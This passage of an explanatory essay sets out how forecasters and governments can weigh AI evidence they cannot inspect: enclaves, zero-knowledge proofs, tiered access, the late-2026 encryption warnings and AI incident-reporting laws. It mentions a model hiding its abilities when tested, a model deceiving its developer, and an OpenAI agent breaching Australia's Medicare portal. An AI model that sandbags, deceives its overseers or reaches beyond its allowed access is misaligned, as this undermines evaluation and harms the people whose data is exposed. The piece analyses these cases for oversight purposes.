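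0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 60%

A reported pass then lowers the forecaster's probability from 20% to 13%. If an enclave rules out false reports, the chance falls from 60% to 20%, and a pass lowers the forecaster's probability to 4.8%.

That is a large improvement, but the remaining 4.8% comes entirely from what the test misses, and encryption cannot reduce it. For example, a model that hides its abilities when it detects the test will also hide them inside an enclave.

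A company could also run the test in ten enclaves and publish only the best result, or test a different model from the one it sells. A public count of tests would address the first problem. For the second, the enclave could publish a hash of the weights it tested, but outsiders would also need proof that the company's public service used the same weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a stated result without revealing the private data that went into it, and it doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker. Suppose Anna is colour-blind and has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. Ben wants to convince her that they are different colours without telling her which is which. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to him again and asks whether she did. If the balls were the same colour, he would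 have a 50% chance of being right each time, and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

Proofs about computer programs use a similar idea. The person making the proof commits to a record of the program's steps, then answers random questions about it. If the record is false, at least one answer will almost certainly be wrong.

In March 2026, Google used such a proof for confidential evidence about encryption. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that a future quantum computer could break the encryption behind most cryptocurrencies with about one-twentieth of the hardware researchers had thought necessary. Google published a proof that it had the key quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations for a quantum computer, but kept the circuits secret.

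Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how Google's program ran a hidden circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the resources the circuit used. A circuit that got one input in 1,000 wrong would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing. But the proof covered only one part of the attack, and the estimated time for a whole attack also depended on assumptions about future hardware. When a company says it has proved a secret result, forecasters should check which part of the claim the proof covers.

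Trail of Bits, a security company, then produced a false proof that passed Google's check and appeared to beat Google's result. It exploited bugs in the program and made no advance in quantum computing. The mathematics had correctly shown that the program ran and gave that output, but the program was wrong. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand.

Craig Gidney, one of the scientists behind the circuits, now advises against the approach and would publish openly, for reasons unrelated to the bugs. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, matched the hidden circuits within about two months, using ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney argues that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem and lets criminals know whom to threaten, and that knowing a solution exists can make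 it easier to find.

His first two objections apply to any believable announcement of a secret discovery, with or without a proof. A proof strengthens them somewhat, because nobody wastes time wondering whether the claim is true. It also gives defenders reliable figures earlier, but a two-month head start is short for people who have to replace encryption.

### Proofs about AI models

None of this involved testing an AI model, and proofs about AI models take much more computation. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token, or piece of a word, to produce a proof for LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. At that rate, proving 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 42 years on the same equipment. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM proved one run of the same model in 388 seconds,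 and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Large, which is about a ninth of the size of LLaMA-2-7B, took 526 seconds on ordinary processors with only 16 tokens of text.

Another problem is that these proofs usually cover a simplified copy of the model that does its arithmetic in whole numbers (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). The model that customers use rounds differently, so the two can give different answers. An honest company might then be unable to prove that its own model produced an output.

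Song proposes proving only random samples of the real model's work. The company publishes a commitment to its model, runs it as usual, and afterwards proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation were correct. If a share s of the work is wrong, the chance that k random checks catch it is:

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − s)^k

The chance that 20 random checks find no errors is about one in a million if half of the work is wrong, but 82% if only 1% is wrong.

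Under Song's default settings, a company can skip or replace just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% means a proof takes about 6.6 times as much computation. With the looser limit, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. Song has not yet proved mathematically that this faster version keeps everything secret.

The looser limit makes sense for Song's purpose of catching companies that charge for one model and secretly run a cheaper one, but much less for safety testing, where a developer might need to change only a few words to hide a dangerous answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also describes a faster method, with checks that take 12 milliseconds, but the proofs include some of the model's weights, which a developer would want to keep private.

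Enclaves are therefore the more practical way to test large models for now. Song objects that they make everyone depend on the chip maker's keys and software, and that they don't work with some AI chips, including Google's TPUs. These criticisms are fair, but a test that requires trusting a chip maker is better than one that would take decades.

Neither tool helps with a claim that no program can check. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration depended on interviews and judgment as well as data. An enclave could confirm that the arithmetic was correct, but not that the employees were right about how much AI had helped them.

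### Tiered access

Some evidence is useful only to people who can examine it themselves. In tiered access, a custodian holds sensitive data and releases different parts to different people, depending on who they are and why they want it.

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used this arrangement for a 2025 paper in *Science* on gaps in the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They published the paper but gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. Researchers requesting access must give their name, institution and purpose, and biosecurity experts review each request. The material is in several tiers according to how dangerous it could be, so someone who needs only a summary doesn't also receive the software. Successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. There are also plans to make material public once it is safe, and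 for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

This has an advantage over an audit that a developer commissions, because the people who produced the evidence don't choose who examines it. Several groups can study it separately, and some can return to it years later with better methods. If they agree, a forecaster can give their conclusion more weight than one reviewer's. But the groups all start from the same files, so they could all miss something the original authors left out.

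The public still has to trust the experts, who may be unable to explain their conclusions without breaking their confidentiality agreements. Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. If every reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten readers and 39% with 50. Tiered access is therefore better suited to evidence that would do limited harm if leaked than to the working details of a weapon.

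The material that Anthropic cut from METR's assessment would be a good candidate for access through a custodian. Anthropic's main concern was that the material could help other AI developers, and a custodian could turn down applicants who work for those developers.

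## How should forecasters have read the encryption warnings of late 2026?

Two separate matters reached the public within a week, and forecasters needed to distinguish them before updating on either. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in other encryption that people already rely on, and they have kept those weaknesses private. Many people treated the two as one story, so reassurance about the papers sounded as if it also covered the private findings.

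### What the lattice papers found

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key, and lets a phone check that an update came from its maker. It depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, the oldest method still in wide use, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different problem and needs smaller keys, now secures much web traffic and most cryptocurrency wallets. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so in 2024 NIST published its first post-quantum standards. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

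ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rest on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, an attacker sees a point slightly off the grid and has to find the nearest point on it. They use structured lattices, whose extra pattern keeps the keys small but might also help an attacker. Unstructured lattices lack that pattern and need larger keys.

Anthropic's models found a way for a quantum computer to solve some structured-lattice problems in far fewer steps than earlier methods, but only for enormous lattices. As Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explained, such a result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as the problem grows. Suppose an old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). These formulas are invented, but they show the pattern:

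| Size n | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 | 2^3,920 |

The new attack is much better at size 16,384 but useless at 256, the size ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Both schemes reach higher security by adding more blocks of size 256, so they stay outside the range where the new attack is better.

The best outside check came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 academic and industry cryptographers. Anthropic had shared the results with several of them on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still far beyond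 practical reach. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the older systems.

Experts disagreed more about the long term. Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, thought the result would force the field back to unstructured lattices, and pointed out that people often improve impractical algorithms. CIRG also expected improvements soon, but was unsure whether they would ever make the real standards easier to break. Anthropic had less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before. These views gave forecasters little reason to expect a break in the next year or two.

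### Why the failed attacks matter

Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on the main lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG treated this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. It then asked AI companies to share more findings of this kind, including "what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they devoted".

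A failed search for a weakness is stronger evidence that none exists if the search was thorough. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a weakness an AI model could find. If a serious effort would have found it 80% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 2%. If the company only looked briefly and had a 10% chance of finding it, the chance falls only to about 9%. Anthropic announced that it had tried and failed to extend its lattice attack into a practical threat, but without knowing how hard it tried, an outsider can't choose between figures like these.

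A full list of the systems that resisted attack would point to the ones that didn't, a problem that CIRG's statement doesn't discuss. The request is easy to grant for lattices, where the attack is public, and much harder for weaknesses that a company wants to hide.

### What outsiders could know, and from whom

| Date | What became public | Independent sources behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 25–29 November | Rumours, Aaronson's posts and news stories about the rumours | One named person who reported private information, then a second who showed he knew about a paper |
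| 30 November | The lattice papers and CIRG's assessment | Anthropic, CIRG and any cryptographer who read the papers |
| 2 December | A National Security Agency (NSA) notice, a statement by three agencies and one by eight companies | At least two AI companies' disclosures, mostly relayed by officials |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI's account of the unpublished weaknesses | Two groups of discoverers, with one jointly written account |
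| 6 December | Summaries of the earlier statements | None that was new |

The rumours began to spread rapidly about a week after Anthropic's briefing on 16 November. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI labs had made one or more major discoveries relevant to deployed encryption. He was much less confident about what they were, and worried that the details had changed in the retelling.

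For his readers, this counted as one source, because even if Aaronson had heard from several people, they could all have learned about the same briefing. Two days later, in *Every call* (2026), Aaronson clarified that he had specific information that a theoretical breakthrough was coming, and that it posed no imminent danger to any system in use. He had also heard endless rumours of more dangerous discoveries, but knew nothing specific about them.

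He took the rumours seriously for two reasons. Earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at the labs had often been right. He also thought it would be astonishing luck if every encryption method survived AI systems that were suddenly so good at mathematics. To see how that second argument works, suppose common encryption depends on seven hard problems, and AI has an independent 5% chance of finding a real weakness in each. The chance of at least one weakness is:

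1 − 0.95^7 = 30%

A forecaster could think it fairly likely that some encryption scheme had a weakness while giving only a 5% chance to a weakness in RSA. Many of the rumours were about RSA specifically, so believing them required much better evidence than believing that some scheme was weak.

Little of the news coverage that weekend added any evidence. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that The Guardian described the rumours on 28 November but noted that no company had confirmed them. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that it had seen no specific, actionable information about an immediate threat. That was probably true, but an exchange would want to calm its customers, and Coinbase would have seen nothing whether or not a lab was keeping a discovery secret.

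CIRG's website, which appeared that weekend, was a better clue. It had a statement marked as forthcoming and listed several leading lattice experts as members, including Daniele Micciancio and Chris Peikert, so an attentive outsider could have guessed the subject. On 29 November, Charles Hoskinson posted his hash of the paper's title, and other people soon guessed the title.

### When the papers seemed to explain the rumours

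On 30 November, many people concluded that the rumours had been about the lattice papers and that the scare was over. The inference was reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

A forecaster might have started with a 30% chance that the labs had found a real weakness in deployed encryption. If rumours this strong had a 60% chance of spreading when the labs had found one and a 20% chance when they hadn't, hearing the rumours raises the probability to 56%. The forecaster then learns that Anthropic had briefed outside cryptographers about a different result. Leaks from that briefing would probably have started the rumours whether or not the labs had found a weakness, so the likelihood ratio drops from 3 to about 1 and the probability returns to about 30%, an effect statisticians call "explaining away".

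But forecasters should have gone back to 30%, not to zero. The lattice papers explained why there were rumours, but were no evidence that the labs had nothing else. If anything, they were a small reason to go above 30%, since they showed that unreleased models could do original work on encryption. Aaronson wrote that day that he still couldn't dismiss the other rumours or trace where they came from.

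A forecaster could also have misread the experts' reassurances. On 1 December, Ryan, who works at Trail of Bits, advised people using the lattice standards to do nothing. That was good advice about lattices, but neither he nor CIRG had assessed an unpublished weakness in anything else.

### Two government notices on one day

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to move to post-quantum encryption immediately. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The same day, it joined the White House's cyber office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, in a calmer statement. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, as The Rupture Brief noted. They are easier to reconcile when set side by side with what the companies wrote three days later:

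| Who wrote it | Main readers | Wording | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | Operators of national security systems | "a significant threat" | Anything from a distant danger to a working attack |
| Three agencies, 2 December | The general public | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | A costly attack on a few targets now, or a cheap one later |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | The general public | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | A costly attack on governments now, or danger to everyone later |

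The agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) suggested that an attack might already be barely practical, but too expensive for all but a few organisations. This is possible, but the agencies' wording fits a purely future danger equally well. The NSA's warning was also weaker than most headlines suggested. It attributed the "significant threat" to the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", as quoted in ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

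The two audiences also have different secrets to protect. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while he doesn't mind who reads his Amazon purchases in 75 years. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once an attack becomes practical. A rule that the cryptographer Michele Mosca popularised tells an organisation when it has a problem:

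years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until an attack works

Suppose an attack will become practical in ten years and switching encryption takes three. A shop whose records must stay secret for two years has time to spare, because 2 + 3 is less than 10. An agency whose secrets must last 75 years is already late. The same discovery could therefore be a significant threat to the NSA's readers but not an immediate one to most people.

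The only new fact in the NSA's notice was that AI companies had privately reported discoveries about encryption in use. Forecasters should have updated on that and given almost no weight to the rest. The White House's June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, had already warned that adversaries were collecting data to decrypt later, and the NSA had announced another set of post-quantum measures on 1 October.

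Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it was not obvious that day whether this meant the lattice papers, but they noticed two clues that it didn't. The NSA referred to "companies" in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. The agency even urged people to adopt them faster, which would have been an odd response to a weakness in lattices.

That evening eight companies endorsed the government's guidance: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Two of them had made the discoveries, and the other six showed at most that they thought the advice sensible, so the endorsements were not eight independent confirmations of the discoveries. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, added a little evidence by confirming that his company had been briefed and calling the matter "a big deal".

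### Guessing the weak algorithm from the NSA's list

The NSA published a list of encryption methods for operators to find and record, without naming a weak algorithm. The list included a family of signatures called EdDSA and elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. It did not include RSA. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code for the programming language Go, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, the most common size, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no new progress on quantum ones.

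The NSA might just have been repeating its old rules when it made the list. Matishak and Martin point out that none of the flagged methods were approved for national security systems anyway. Two other details favour Valsorda's reading. The NSA allowed 2,048-bit RSA as a last resort for old systems, although by conventional estimates it is somewhat weaker than the 256-bit curves on the list. It also accepted a widely available method that combines ML-KEM with an older curve, which Valsorda describes as a reversal of its previous advice. An agency repeating old rules would have had no reason to accept that method, though one worried only about speed might have.

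Altogether, the guidance might have been twice as likely if the weakness was in 256-bit curves as if it was elsewhere. A forecaster who had put the probability that it was in the curves at 50% would then raise it to 67%. That is high enough for an engineer to start replacing the curves, but not high enough to report as a fact that they are weak.

Prince went further and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. He had been briefed, while Valsorda and Bellovin were working only from public documents. But Shostack (2026) records in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then retreated to "follow the NSA guidelines", which still allow RSA. Bellovin took the NSA's acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems had made no progress on factoring. Prince's first message could have reflected something in his briefing or haste, and his retreat makes haste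 more plausible.

Forecasters got little help from the usual experts. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wrote on 4 December that NIST had published one brief statement, late the previous day, with no technical details. Academic cryptographers were mostly quiet, and he understood that those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. Their silence was therefore close to worthless as evidence, and the people who were free to talk didn't know the details.

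### An update over three hypotheses

On 1 December, a forecaster could have divided the possibilities for what the labs were holding back into three:

- **Theory only:** results like the lattice papers, with no bearing on encryption as people use it.
- **Real weakness:** a flaw in deployed encryption that nobody can yet exploit in practice.
- **Practical break:** an attack that somebody with enough money could carry out now.

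Suppose the starting probabilities are 70%, 25% and 5%. The last two add up to the 30% from the earlier example. The forecaster then estimates how likely the government's warning was under each hypothesis, multiplies, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%:

| | Theory only | Real weakness | Practical break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on 1 December | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Chance of the government's warning | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
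| Product | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Probability on 2 December | 28% | 60% | 12% |

The chance of 0.1 allows for officials overreacting to a theoretical result, which would have been surprising but possible. Schneier (2026) wrote in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the NSA's call surprised him because the replacement algorithms are all relatively new. Some critics might prefer 0.2, since the NSA often promotes these standards. That would raise the probability of "theory only" from 28% to 44%.

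The warning was equally likely whether the encryption had a real weakness or a practical break, so it didn't change the relative odds of the two. A real weakness was still five times as probable as a practical break. People who concluded from "the NSA is worried" that "somebody can read my messages" overlooked this.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their findings. They wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Press reports cited in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had already linked both companies to the warning, so the statement was useful mainly for its account of how serious the weaknesses were.

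Suppose the chance of such a statement was 0.05 if the labs had only theory, 0.8 if they had a real weakness and 0.15 if they had a practical break:

| | Theory only | Real weakness | Practical break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on 2 December | 28% | 60% | 12% |
| Chance of the companies' statement | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Product | 0.014 | 0.48 | 0.018 |
| Probability on 5 December | 3% | 94% | 3.5% |

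These probabilities must be conditional on the earlier warning. Officials had consulted the companies before giving their own reassurance on 2 December, so the companies' reassurance on 5 December partly repeated theirs.

The figure of 0.15 needs the most thought, because it is the chance that the companies would have called the weaknesses no immediate threat even if somebody could exploit them now. If it was four times as high, the probability of a practical break is about 13%:

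| Chance of the same reassurance under a practical break | Probability of a practical break |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% |
| 0.15 | 3.5% |
| 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 13% |

There are arguments for both ends of this table. The companies would look terrible if an attack followed a false reassurance, and they also risked legal trouble for false statements because both were preparing to sell shares to the public. But the government had a say in what they disclosed, and officials who knew of a practical break might have wanted to prevent a panic while people replaced their systems.

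Even if a break existed, the companies might not have had to lie. An attack that costs a fortune for each key would be a practical break for a government with a few valuable targets, but arguably no immediate threat to the public. Suppose the 12% on 2 December was 9% for an expensive break and 3% for a cheap one. If the companies' wording had a 0.6 chance under an expensive break and a 0.05 chance under a cheap one, the reassurance changes those probabilities to about 10% and 0.3%. It is good evidence that criminals can't empty bank accounts, but it barely helps forecasters judge what a rich intelligence agency could do.

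How much this matters depends on the forecaster's prior. Here are three people who used the same chances for the government's warning and ended up with these probabilities of a practical break:

| Starting probabilities (theory, weakness, break) | If they trust the companies (0.15) | If they don't (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: 90%, 9%, 1% | 2% | 7% |
| The forecaster above: 70%, 25%, 5% | 3.5% | 13% |
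| Alarmist: 30%, 40%, 30% | 12% | 36% |

All three now think "theory only" is unlikely, and each gives a real weakness a probability of at least 87% if they trust the companies. The evidence largely settled whether the labs had something real, but not whether anyone could already use it. After seeing the same documents, the alarmist and the sceptic still differ on that second question by about 10 percentage points if both trust the companies, and by 29 points if neither does.

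### What people did, and what the market did

Actions can be better evidence than statements if they are expensive and hard to reverse. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they were moving up the migration of their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and finishing the critical ones sooner. The June order gave federal agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 for signatures and until 2035 for everything else.

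A company that had found only theoretical results would be very unlikely to do this. The date is also evidence against a practical break, because a company that knew of one would probably want to replace its encryption in weeks. Suppose the chance of choosing early 2027 was 0.03 with only theoretical results, 0.4 with a real weakness and 0.1 with a practical break. Updating the 2 December probabilities with these figures gives about 3%, 92% and 5%. This is close to the earlier result, but it doesn't rely on the companies' word that there was no immediate threat.

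One weakness of this argument is that large migrations are slow, so early 2027 might be the fastest date possible even in an emergency. Using 0.3 instead of 0.1 brings the probability of a practical break back to 13%. The migration is also only a promise so far, made in the same statement as the reassurance, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply the two as if they were separate evidence.

According to Mowshowitz's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, one of the 256-bit curves. The announcement strongly supports Valsorda's guess if the two companies had seen the private findings, but adds no support if they were only following the NSA's public list. Google had signed the companies' joint endorsement, so it may have known more than the public, but signing didn't require a briefing.

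Advice to ordinary people is also evidence. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the news "a big deal, but not the end of the world" and told users to keep their software up to date. Valsorda wanted to make moving to post-quantum encryption his top priority in cryptography, but thought ordinary flaws that let attackers run code remotely might still matter more. These experts apparently had no private information, so their calm shows only that the public evidence did not justify panic.

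Aaronson, Bellovin and Valsorda all expressed their views in words, though numerical forecasts would have been more useful. The nearest thing to a market forecast was the price of bitcoin, whose signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that the price was at a two-year low on 3 December. Bitcoin Magazine's figures, relayed by The Rupture Brief, show that it fell roughly 28%, from about $59,600 at Tuesday's close to about $43,200 on Saturday afternoon.

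The direction of bitcoin's price is informative, but the size of the move isn't a usable forecast of a break. If a break would make bitcoin worthless and nothing else had changed, a 28% fall would mean that traders had raised their probability of a break by 28 percentage points. If a break would only halve the price, because users could move to new signatures in time, the same fall would mean a rise of about 55 points. Traders may also have been selling because they expected other people to panic.

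The reaction to the companies' statement is easier to interpret. Bitcoin rose about 3% within three minutes and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The statement didn't mention elliptic curves, so bitcoin's owners learned very little from it about the algorithm they depend on.

### What alarmists and dismissers each got right

The alarmists were right that AI labs had serious unpublished discoveries about encryption that people were using. They believed this before any company or government had confirmed it, and partly for good reasons, since earlier rumours had been accurate and the models were improving very quickly. But many of their specific claims were unsupported or false. Nobody has produced evidence of a fast method for factoring large numbers, and Mowshowitz found people using the word "cracked", which goes beyond anything the companies or the government confirmed.

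False claims kept appearing after the facts were partly known. On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli jokingly claimed that there was a proof of P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently do everything quantum computers can, including breaking RSA. OpenAI's Mark Chen flatly denied it. The denial was useful, but companies often refuse to comment on rumours because, if they denied every false one, people could infer from their silence that a rumour was true.

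People who dismissed the warnings were right about the lattice papers. Knodel (2026) correctly pointed out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break the encryption built on it. She also thought waiting to communicate can be the responsible choice. Those who dismissed the warnings were also right that nobody had publicly demonstrated an attack, which was still true on 6 December.

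They wrongly assumed that the discovery they could see was the only one. Some were also sure that only a quantum computer could threaten encryption, and one critic demanded that Aaronson's university fire him for suggesting otherwise. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, notes that AI rather than a quantum computer found the new flaws. An attack might still need a quantum computer, but how quickly the companies are migrating their own systems suggests that they aren't waiting for one.

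Aaronson received much of the abuse but made fewer mistakes than most of his critics. He said separately how confident he was in the theoretical result, in the existence of something more dangerous, and in the details of the rumours. A reader who kept those claims separate would have been unlikely to be misled on 30 November, when the lattice papers came out and the worst seemed to be over.

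## How should governments act on evidence they cannot publish?

The officials who issued the encryption warnings knew about the discoveries because AI companies had chosen to tell them. Several laws now require companies to report some dangers, but most of these reports are confidential. A government may therefore have to decide how to act on alarming evidence about an AI model that voters, judges and outside experts can't examine.

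### What companies must report

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. Two similar laws, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), take effect in January 2027. Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, from July 2025, to show that they comply with its AI Act.

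| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Periodic summary | No separate report |
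| What the public gets | Redacted safety documents, and yearly totals from 2027 | Redacted safety documents, and yearly totals from 2028 | Redacted audit reports from 2028 | Summaries, where these help to manage the risk |
| Who is protected for speaking up | Employees who work on these risks | Nobody, under this law | Employees who report in good faith | Workers at companies that sign |

The deadlines are less demanding than they look, because California and New York define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. It covers a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), as well as the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, that leads to death or injury. The only kind that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

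Capability evidence is therefore mostly missing from the incident reports. A researcher who uses a model to find a weakness in common encryption has no incident to report. The finding might belong in the company's summary of risks from internal use, but the laws limit "catastrophic risk" to expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control. A company could reasonably decide that its cryptography research fit none of these categories. California's emergency office probably had no legal right to be told about the discoveries of late 2026.

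Those summaries were originally going to be public, but late amendments made them confidential and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Making the summaries confidential deprived forecasters of the evidence they most lack, which is about models that nobody outside the company can use.

The redaction rules in California and New York are better. Companies may cut material from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they cut and why. Readers therefore learn that something is missing, which is the first premise of the unravelling argument, but neither law gives outsiders a way to contest a cut.

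Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Grossman's premises rarely hold for AI, so this ban isn't enough on its own. The fines are also small. A first violation costs up to $1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that New York's law has no whistleblower protections. California's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It lets them report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but doesn't cover talking to journalists. BillTrack50 reports that Illinois's law forbids retaliation against employees who report violations in good faith, but also exempts some information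 from freedom-of-information requests.

Illinois will give the public the most information. From 2028, large developers must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of each annual audit, according to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. The Illinois Senate Democrats say incident reports will go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. If one office did nothing, the other could notice.

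California's first yearly total of AI incidents may well be zero, because only very serious incidents count. That would be weak evidence about what the models can do.

### Reviews that officials kept quiet

Governments also learn a lot outside these laws. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let the US institute now called CAISI test their models before release. The agreements are voluntary, so a company can leave, and they don't require officials to publish what they find.

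VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models in what was "like a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or his sources. The claim is plausible because the public already knew of two interventions, the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but only this report supports the claim that there were several.

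VandeHei also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling officials since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics of encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. That account fits a real weakness better than a break that already works in practice. The timing suggests that officials had months to consider their response, while everyone else had days.

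Secret reviews also make an unexplained delay harder to interpret, because forecasters don't know how many models officials reviewed and how many they held.

California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a confidentiality clause in a federal testing agreement could override the state's disclosure rules.

### The Medicare breach

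In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't find out until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

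The three American laws probably wouldn't have required a report, even if they had all been in force and covered harm in Australia, because the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The EU Code comes closer to requiring one, since it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, though a company could argue that this one wasn't serious.

A three-month delay in reporting can be harmful even when the first intrusion does little damage. Suppose the agent got in through a gap that stayed open, and each month there was a 5% chance that someone malicious would find it too. Over three months the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With a report after three days, it is about 0.5%. Investigators also lose evidence if an organisation deletes its access logs before it knows it needs them.

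Missing incidents also make forecasts less accurate. A forecaster who knew of only two of the three similar intrusions in the first half of the year would have underestimated the rate by a third. Minor incidents are the most useful for estimating a rate because there are more of them, but the state laws leave most of them out.

A company may need weeks to work out what its agent did. New York's rule allows for this because its 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A law could therefore cover smaller incidents without punishing companies for investigating first.

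### When disagreement about the risk doesn't matter

Evidence that a government can't publish matters much less if the right decision is the same without it. Let p be the probability of harm, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of acting and r the share of the loss that acting would prevent. The expected costs are:

doing nothing: p × L

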